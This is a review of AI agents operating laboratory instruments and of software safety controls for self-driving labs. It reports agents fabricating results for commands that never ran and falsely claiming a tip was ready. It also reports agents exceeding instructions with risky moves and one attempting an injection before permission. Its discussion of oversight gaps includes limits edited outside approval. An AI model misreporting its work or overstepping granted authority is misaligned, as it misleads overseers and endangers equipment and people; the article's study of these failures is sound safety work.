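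In one test, the researchers deliberately bent the tip without telling the agent. The agent reported seeing the sample's lattice, the regular grid of atoms that shows a tip is ready, but the operator looked at the image and rejected the claim. The agent then noticed that the current spiked over a completely smooth area and suggested that a second point on the tip was carrying current. It never suggested that the tip was bent, and it stopped after trying every procedure it had. A person then took over and could not get a full lattice either, so the agent's failure to repair the tip is weak evidence against it. The false report is stronger evidence, because without the operator the laboratory might have started measuring with a useless tip.

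Software might have caught that error. After the runs, Cheng and colleagues scored each image by how far four peaks from the expected lattice stood out from the background. The tips that the agents delivered and a human expert accepted scored between 79.5 and 295.4. The person's best effort with the bent tip scored 46, and three runs that ended without a usable tip scored below 26. There were too few runs to establish a safe cut-off, and the researchers used the score only alongside an expert's inspection.

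### Reporting work that never ran

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent that processes X-ray data at Argonne's synchrotron. When asked to compare two detector calibrations, leading models returned a full report, with a table of detector positions, the sizes of the output files and a check that the results were identical. None of the commands had run, and the files did not exist.

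One cause was an ordinary software fault. The models send commands through a gateway that can drop a command without reporting it, and they then describe the results as if the command had run. Anyone grading only the report would count the command as successful.

APEXA now checks each reply against the commands that ran. If a reply contains a command but nothing ran, the software rejects it and prompts the model again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. This check seems to depend on the reply containing a command, so an invented result without one might get through. Tripathi and colleagues do not give a rate for fabricated reports before or after they added the check.

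A command that runs successfully can also give a misleading result. To fit a crystal structure to a diffraction pattern, the agent must choose a starting structure. The software can report a successful fit even when the final values are almost the same as the starting ones. The log would then show a completed step, although the data had barely influenced the answer.

### Holding on to an explanation

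The tunnelling microscope uses a stepping motor to move the tip to a new area. When the motor jammed, the researchers did not tell the agent at first. The agent noticed that something was wrong and guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it ordered larger moves. It later recognised that it could not infer how far the tip had gone from the number of steps it had ordered, but it did not identify the jam. The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage. Even so, the next 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

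The agent could have tested its guess by comparing images from before and after a move. If the same defects are still in view, the tip has hardly moved. Cheng and colleagues later used this method to confirm the jam. They note that the agent considered only explanations from its lessons, such as dirty surfaces, double tips and glue.

Telling an agent about a fault does not guarantee that it will adapt. When the prompt described the jam from the start, Claude Opus 5 made four moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked each one and finished the job. Given the same prompt, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini began with moves of 200 and 500 steps, but then repeatedly ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps and never produced a usable tip.

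This kind of error may be common. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 percent of cases. Those figures cover scientific tasks in general, so they don't measure how often agents make errors with laboratory instruments.

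### Planning steps the equipment cannot perform

*LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on robots that operate laboratory instruments, notes that agents planning such work struggle to respect constraints on vessels, volumes and safety. The soft-matter survey by Chen and colleagues warns that a language model's unchecked suggestions can break physical or safety limits in subtle ways. Documented examples include GPT-5's overfilled wells at Ginkgo and the move that VERID blocked because the pipette tips would not fit into the trough. A simple rule can catch such errors, but someone must first anticipate them and write the rule.

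An agent can also miss a step that the equipment allows. With a new, straight tip in the tunnelling microscope, an agent searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean area, then suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. A person instead turned the sample holder 120 degrees, which exposed a fresh area, and the agent finished 29 minutes later. The tip had probably been close to ready all along. The agent had no command for turning the holder, and nobody had taught it that the holder could turn.

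### Going beyond instructions

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by touch, using a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) told an agent running on GPT-4o to change the cantilever, and it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. When they told it to take an image and calculate friction, it again did more than they had asked. They call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in another model too. Failure to follow instructions spoiled 15 percent of GPT-4o's attempts. Permission checks can block some unrequested actions, but not extra steps that the agent is normally allowed to take.

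### AFMBench

Those cases come from AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks that Mandal and colleagues ran on a real atomic force microscope. They classed 56 as basic and 44 as advanced, and 69 of the 100 needed more than one software tool. A planning program passed each job to one of two helper agents. One looked up commands in the microscope's documentation and wrote Python code to operate it, and the other processed and analysed the images.

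| Model | Overall error rate | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | Job sent to the wrong helper (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.7% | Faulty code (32%) |

The figure for GPT-4o is doubtful. Its error types add up to 38.3 percent, and Mandal and colleagues elsewhere give its success rate as 65 percent, which implies an error rate of 35 percent. GPT-4o was the best of the four models by any of these figures.

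GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3 percent of tasks that needed only the documentation, 56.7 percent of those that needed only calculation and 33.3 percent of those that needed only image analysis. If errors in different skills were independent, it should have succeeded in about 50 percent of tasks combining documentation with calculation and 29 percent of those combining documentation with image analysis. It actually succeeded in 36.7 and 23.3 percent, so combining skills seems to have caused some extra failures.

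Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models in earlier question-and-answer tests on materials science, but it did much worse than GPT-4o at the microscope. It succeeded in 85.3 percent of the tasks that relied only on documentation, so the gap does not mean that it could not operate the instrument. More than half of its errors came from sending work to the wrong helper, and a test of scientific knowledge does not measure how well a model chooses the right one. Mandal and colleagues got similar results when they connected the model to the tools in a different way.

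OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The types of error the models made have stayed more relevant than the scores.

### Tests from 2026

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) describes 53 tests of agents for an X-ray microscope, run with 105 combinations of models and settings. Johnson and Abshire both work for Zeiss, which makes microscopes. Nearly all the working combinations could carry out single actions, such as moving an axis or taking an image, but most failed several of the long procedures.

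The agent also attempted five new tasks with a 3D-printed plastic object about 29 millimetres across. It had to centre the object, measure it, scan it in three dimensions, choose an exposure and count the holes wider than 1 millimetre. Counting the holes was the least reliable task, because the agent wrote new image-analysis code each time. Moving the instrument and calculating distances went better, because the agent used existing tools that accounted for the instrument's calibration. The best combination ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, so newer models may write better code.

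A good score on these tests was also a poor predictor of success on new tasks. Johnson and Abshire trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for new combinations on familiar tasks but only 0.55 for unfamiliar tasks.

Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, tested newer models on 52 problems from real laboratories' records. An agent receives a laboratory's notes and data up to a certain date, then asks for experiments in ordinary language. Another AI system returns the recorded results or calculates them from similar measurements. The agents touch no hardware, so this tests their choice of experiments and not their handling of instruments. (*EmbodiedLab* (2026) covers handling, with a simulated robot and bench.)

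Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2, while the other models scored between 5.4 and 31.7. A route that Wan and Zhu took from the experts' records scored 97.8, but it relied on hindsight. The scoring is strict, since an agent gets zero for a task if it misses any essential point.

Wan and Zhu traced 16 of Opus 5.5's zero scores to their causes. In seven, the agent accepted an explanation without testing it. In four, it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. Only four came from misreading or misreporting results. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave results about 30 percent too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the step that transferred 1 microlitre of sample. That step delivered only about 70 percent of the intended amount. The agent could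 have tested it by diluting the sample tenfold and transferring 10 microlitres, which should have raised the result by about 40 percent if the small transfer was at fault.

Most failures did not come from too small a budget for experiments. Thirteen of the 21 failed runs ended with more than 10 percent of that budget unused. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for the other eight, two passed.

### Robin's repeated analyses

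Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with Finch, an agent that analyses data. FutureHouse used it to look for drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, a year after the preprint. The figures below come from the preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

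Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye take in and digest waste, and suggested drugs to try. People ran all the physical experiments. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, but people made some of the scientific choices. For example, Robin proposed feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they were available.

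The beads glow only after a cell has taken them in. A flow cytometer passes the cells through a laser and measures the glow of each one. The analyst must first decide which signals come from single, living cells, and scientists differ in how they decide. Finch's choices can also vary between runs on the same data and prompt, so Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine their conclusions.

The researchers also sequenced RNA from cells treated with the drug Y-27632 to see which genes had become more or less active. Finch analysed these data eight times. Each gene reported as changed had shown a significant change in the same direction in at least five of the eight analyses.

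Requiring at least five of the eight analyses to select a gene protects well against random mistakes. If each analysis had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly selecting a particular gene, at least five would select it only about once in 2,300 times. The rule protects much less against shared mistakes, because every analysis used the same data and the same agent. A separate human analysis is a better check for those, and it gave similar results for the RNA data.

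Finch found that cells treated with the drug ripasudil took in 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while the human analysis of the same experiment found 1.75 times. Both results suggest that the drug works in these cells. The main difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the person also subtracted background glow. That cannot explain the lower human figure, because subtracting the same background from both groups raises the ratio. With readings of 175 and 100 and a background of 10, for example, the ratio rises from 1.75 to 1.83. A different choice of cells is a more likely cause.

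The *Nature* version added tests in cells grown from human retinal stem cells, according to Rodriques and colleagues. A treatment would still need more preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia notes.

### Co-Scientist at a reactor

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes how Google researchers connected Co-Scientist, a group of agents based on the Gemini models, to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases. They had Co-Scientist design a safe way to make MXenes, which are sheets of metal carbide or nitride only a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material with important similarities to the intended one, but the researchers say they need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

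The experiment therefore shows that the proposed procedure made something, but not yet that the product is an MXene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that operating an instrument successfully and reaching a valid scientific conclusion need separate checks. A-Lab's misidentified compounds support this argument.

Gemini also adapted recipes for three single-layer semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and each semiconductor grew on the first attempt. In biology, Co-Scientist predicted how engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished measurements, so it could not have found the answers in the literature. The paper's abstract reports no failed experiments and no mistakes that a person caught. Without a count of failed recipes, the three successes do not give a success rate.

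### Is training the obstacle?

In May 2026 Bisht and colleagues argued that agents are useful collaborators but that their training makes them unsuited to doing natural science autonomously. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failures and much practical knowledge, so they see few examples of when to abandon an idea. Developers then train them to give answers that people prefer, which pushes them towards the accepted view. Bisht and colleagues argue that adding a literature search, a memory or a second agent as critic cannot fix this, because the agent still chooses among ideas from the same model. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the underlying model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the software around it for 1.5 percent.

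Bisht and colleagues tested for narrow thinking by asking 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that built on published papers. For papers on materials, the average similarity in meaning was 0.72 between proposals from the same model and 0.64 between proposals from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the proposals being compared all had to extend the same paper.

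The strongest evidence that agents don't just rely on remembered literature comes from one part of TwinLab-Bench, in which Wan and Zhu altered the hidden facts of a laboratory but left the agent's starting documents unchanged. An agent relying on memory would have given the original answer, but in eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the altered facts. This is a much better result than in the earlier experiment by Gupta and colleagues, whose agents did just as well when the data were shuffled.

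The researchers damaged a tip on a real tunnelling microscope, and an agent restored it in 71 minutes without help, changing its plan twice when images did not match its expectations. Claude Opus 5 repaired a different tip in 116 minutes of operation, despite a jammed motor. A human expert confirmed both results. The agents had needed lessons in practical skills, which supports the claim that published papers leave such knowledge out. They kept those lessons as written notes and procedures, so the model did not need retraining.

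Bisht and colleagues also argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem. In TwinLab-Bench, larger models and more reasoning time both raised the score, but even Opus 5.5 often accepted untested explanations. Newer models also differ in their training, so their progress does not show that size was enough, and developers may already be fixing part of the problem. Bisht and colleagues would go further by training models in scientific simulations and giving agents an explicit record of their beliefs to update after each result.

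Training matters less for some other errors. APEXA's check for unexecuted commands works with different models without retraining. Johnson and Abshire's agent was more reliable when it used existing tools than when it wrote its own code.

Bisht and colleagues also object that people still choose the problem, which was true of these successes too. People gave Robin a disease to work on and told the microscope agents to prepare a tip. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI draws researchers towards questions that are easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent.

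## What should an agent be allowed to do to laboratory equipment?

King points out that an agent's wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people, whereas a person can correct its false statements. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested one way to limit that risk on a real LC-MS machine. Their agent chose what to measure and interpreted the results, but its requests reached the instrument only through software checks it could not bypass, within limits a researcher had approved.

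The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, was looking for the best way to make 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, one of a family of compounds used in dyes. The reaction needs an oxidant, a chemical that removes electrons from the starting material. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls, or 28 wells in total. Chemists reviewed the plan and mixed everything by hand, so the agent controlled only the measurements.

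### From a request to an injection

Before the campaign, the agent drafted its limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it could use. (An injection is one LC-MS run on one sample.) The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on "agent execution", which the researcher could switch off at any time. Each request then went through the same steps:

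1. Software on the laboratory's server checked that agent execution was on, that nobody had pressed the emergency stop, and that the request was within the approved limits.
2. The database service checked that the sample existed and belonged to one of the researcher's projects. It then created a record of the measurement, before the run began.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked that the method was on an approved list, that the instrument was ready and that its queue of up to 20 runs had room.
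4. The software checked the status immediately after submission, in case the run had failed to start. The instrument's own safety interlocks still applied.
5. When the run finished, another program copied the results to the agent's workspace and prompted it to continue.

If a request failed a check, the agent received an explanation and could try something else. Only the first step seems to check the injection limit and the permitted wells, so a bug there could let through an extra injection. The later steps would accept that injection if it used a registered sample and an approved method.

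### What the checks stopped

The agent made 465 tool calls, many of them to read records or analyse data. The software refused or deferred 12.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled agent execution | 1 |
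| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Ten of the 12 blocked requests came when the agent tried to submit wells. Since 31 of its injections went ahead, roughly one submission in four failed a check. Most of the blocked requests would have wasted instrument time rather than caused harm. Only one tested the agent's authority, when the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had allowed it. After the refusal, the agent posted the request in the project's chat room and waited for permission.

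All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The checks blocked nothing in that time, so this is better evidence that the agent could work within its limits than that the software would stop an agent that kept trying to exceed them.

### Two failed transfers and one good oxidant

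The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. Every well contained the same amount of acetanilide, an internal standard the chemists added after the reaction. If a reading shows acetanilide but no product, the reaction probably failed, but if it shows neither, the sample probably never reached the instrument. The agent flagged two wells, B2 and C4, as possible failed transfers, and organic chemists agreed.

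Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The largest amount, in well E4, gave about 30 percent of the theoretical yield. No other oxidant produced more than 8.2 percent as much product as E4. The best amount of permanganate is less certain. From the smallest amount to the largest, the four wells gave 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent of E4's product. Each amount was tested only once, so an error in mixing one well by hand could explain the odd pattern.

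The agent measured the product itself. This mattered because the mixtures containing hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, used up nearly all the starting material but made little of the dye. A loop that measured only how much starting material was used up would have favoured the wrong recipes.

### Replaying the plate with fewer injections

The researcher had asked for every well, so the physical campaign did not test the agent's ability to choose among them. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same agent and checks with a simulated instrument in 23 campaigns with different limits. The instrument returned a well's stored data only after the agent had selected that well.

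| Injections allowed | Campaigns that found E4 | Chance that a random selection includes E4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically first measured E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. The agent never named a condition as the best without having measured it.

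Random order is easy to beat on this plate. The agent had information on which oxidant was in each row, how the amounts increased across the columns and which wells were controls. A fixed rule could use the same information by testing every oxidant at one amount and then testing the other three amounts of the best one. Going by the plate's final readings, this rule would have reached E4 within nine injections, not counting repeats of failed wells. If it had started with the largest amounts, it would have needed only five. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with a fixed rule or with Bayesian optimisation, and tested only this plate. The replay therefore shows that the agent can choose sensibly, but it does not show that a laboratory needs an agent for this job.

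With 12 or more injections, every campaign also reproduced the full ranking of the six oxidant systems. However, three of the six were too close to rank reliably on the real plate. The simulator returned the same stored readings, with the same noise, every time.

In the one campaign that allowed 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached E4 only at its 21st injection, despite an instruction in its prompt to minimise injections. The numerical limit seems to have influenced the search more than the instruction did, although a single run can't establish that.

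### Gaps in the Toronto limits

About 20 minutes after approving the physical campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's database record, outside the approval process. The software compares each request with whatever limits the record contains, so a mistaken edit or an intruder's edit could have had the same effect. The laboratory could close this gap by treating every change as a new version that needs its own approval.

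The limit also covered only injections made within the campaign. The campaign used 20, and another 12 took place outside it. The agent submitted 11 of those 12 as single runs, which it could do whenever agent execution was on. A laboratory that wants to cap an agent's total use of an instrument would need a separate limit.

The Toronto system's emergency stop blocks new requests and keeps the campaign from continuing, but it lets a run already in progress finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute LC-MS run, but an overheating reactor needs a stop that acts on the equipment. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* says that unattended operation requires a formal safety case, documented limits and validated stop functions. The Toronto system had documented limits, but its stop had not been used in a real campaign.

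None of the checks covers chemistry, so they would accept any registered well that is within the limits, whatever it contains. Liu and colleagues propose adding a chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before the researcher approves a campaign.

### Separating conversation from execution

The Toronto design lets the agent reason and propose freely, but fixed software determines whether a command runs. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) call these powers conversational authority and execution authority in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*. They propose that nothing run unless the complete plan fits a schema, much as GPT-5's plates at Ginkgo had to. If a value is missing or invalid, the system asks the user about it instead of guessing.

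Many AI systems already check individual commands this way. Strickland and colleagues want to check the whole sequence, because steps that are valid separately can fail together. In their example, one step loads a dataset and the next trains a model on a column the dataset does not have. In a laboratory, three commands might each add 80 microlitres to a 200-microlitre well. Each command is within the limit, but the third would overflow the well.

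The researchers interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial organisations, who wanted both reliable execution and the freedom to change plans in conversation. They then had three language models score 20 existing systems on those two qualities, from 1 to 5. Only two systems scored at least 3.5 on both. The scores describe each system's design, not its performance. Most of the researchers work for Intellegens, which sells machine-learning software, and the interviewees came from its customers and contacts.

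The main drawback is that the system can run only operations someone has already described. A laboratory that makes the same product every week can spread the work of writing schemas over many runs, but one trying a new technique may find that no schema exists for it. A pointless experiment can also pass a schema's checks, as at Ginkgo. Strickland and colleagues designed their system for computational work and have not yet tested it in use. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) applies schemas to instruments and deals with practical obstacles, such as facilities that may forbid cloud-hosted agents.

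### Incompatible chemicals

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, lists toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the primary risks in chemistry and materials science. Self-driving laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the harm from most accidents. Each of the Toronto reactions, for example, had a volume of 0.2 millilitres. Small quantities offer less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply. In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, Leong, Griesbach and colleagues (2025) compare these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and argue that safety has to become a priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

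*ChemTriage* (2026) describes a review of synthesis plans before they run. The review covers the current batch of each reagent, the available apparatus and the planned safety controls, and it separates missing information from confirmed incompatibilities. In the Toronto screen, for example, nobody had independently measured the concentration of the hypochlorite stock, but a laboratory can supply that missing information with a test. Mixing hypochlorite with a strong acid is a known incompatibility because it releases toxic chlorine gas, so a plan that calls for it has to change.

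*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, proposes operating limits that cover chemical incompatibilities, maximum temperatures and pressures, areas closed to robots and the required order of steps. Software would block any command that broke a limit, whatever the agent's reasoning. These rules protect people only if the contents of each bottle are correctly identified, and the paper lists misidentified materials among the causes of incidents in automated chemistry.

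A measurement error can make a safety check fail in the same way. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced both the intended molecule and an unexpected one with the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system went on to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was in immediate danger, but a safety rule would have been applied to the wrong list of ingredients. The laboratory later added nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish such molecules.

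### Overheating

*Safe-SDL* combines two protections against overheating. One is a control barrier function, which restricts a machine more tightly as it approaches a limit. In a simple version for temperature, the rule is:

heating rate ≤ γ(T_max − T)

T is the current temperature, T_max is the limit and γ sets how conservatively the controller limits heating. With a limit of 80 degrees Celsius and a γ of 0.1 per minute, the controller allows heating of up to 2 degrees per minute at 60 degrees, but only 0.2 degrees per minute at 78. If the agent commands 5 degrees per minute at 60 degrees, the controller reduces the rate to 2, but it would leave a command of 1 unchanged.

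This works only while the equipment can still control the temperature. Some reactions produce heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and by then it is too late to turn down the heater. *Safe-SDL* therefore also requires a simulation before each action. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the action and tests the predicted result against the limits. It sends the command only after these steps, then watches the sensors and confirms the final state.

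In the paper's example, an agent gives a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the mixture would reach 300 degrees, so the software rejects the command and suggests a slower addition. The agent then plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts the plan. If the mixture started at 20 degrees and released its heat evenly over that time, the cooling system would have to offset a rise of about 9 degrees per minute.

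Even the slower plan carries a risk. The reaction doesn't use up the catalyst, so if the cooling failed halfway, the catalyst already in the vessel could keep the reaction going after the drops stopped. Slowly adding one of the main ingredients instead would be safer, because the reaction would run out of it. The prediction also depends on knowing how much heat the reaction releases, which may not have been measured for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions in such cases. It presents the catalyst example as a real intervention but gives no measurements from it. It leaves results from its own deployments to later versions.

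Long waits need checks too, because a reaction can overheat while no command is running. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose rules that apply over time, such as keeping the temperature below a limit throughout a two-hour reaction. If the temperature readings stopped arriving, the software could block further actions or shut the process down safely, instead of treating the last safe reading as current. The group has built an early version of the control software but has not yet validated its safety on hardware.

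### Spills and fires

Software can prevent some spills by adding up volumes before a run, as VERID does. But this arithmetic uses the recorded volume, which is wrong if an earlier transfer failed or a container leaked. *Safe-SDL* calls for sensors that confirm each delivery, for example by weighing the vessel. A balance would also reveal a leak if the software compared the weight with the expected value before adding more liquid.

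*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cameras that look for accidents already under way. Infrared cameras watch for fires, which could be worse near mobile robots because their lithium batteries are flammable. Other cameras check whether people are wearing protective equipment or have collapsed. In tests with data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, the system's performance at spotting hazards reached 88 percent. That makes it a useful addition to smoke detectors and interlocks, but not a replacement for them.

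### What human approval costs

*Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Control everything, with AI giving advice |
| 1 | Approve every step |
| 2 | Watch continuously while the AI works |
| 3 | Stand by while the AI works within strict limits |
| 4 | Check periodically |
| 5 | Nothing; the paper considers this level unachievable at present |

The Toronto campaign was closest to level 3 and would have been much slower at level 1. For example, a campaign of 20 injections of 15 minutes each would take 5 hours without approvals, but 8 hours and 20 minutes if each injection waited an average of 10 minutes for approval. A single approval at the start would add only 10 minutes. If approvals had to wait until morning, the instrument would sit idle all night. A researcher could approve several injections in advance, but then the agent couldn't use the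 result of one to choose the next.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published a good measurement of how safety checks affect a laboratory's output. Zhang and colleagues list this as a question for future tests. Automated checks probably cause little delay on a slow instrument such as an LC-MS machine, but a detailed simulation before every action could hold up a fast one.

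Frequent approval requests can also make people less careful. After a hundred harmless requests, a reviewer may approve the next without reading it. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could become a rubber stamp as laboratories get faster and more complex, and recommends showing people unusual events and important decisions instead of constant routine data. Approving a whole campaign at once lets the reviewer focus on one decision, but the reviewer can't foresee every result that might make the plan unsafe.

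Another option is to require human approval only for actions not stated in the protocol, which lets routine work continue overnight. Cong, a researcher quoted in the biotechnology magazine GEN, recommends giving agents this rule. But an instruction in a prompt works only if the agent follows it, and agents in the microscope tests sometimes did more than researchers had asked. The Toronto software enforced its limits outside the agent, so it would have blocked a request to use an unapproved method even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

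*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory move up a level after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of operations without an incident. An incident would move it back down until people had found and fixed the cause. Hundreds of operations are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If 300 operations pass without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, which a laboratory might accept for wasted injections but not for explosions.
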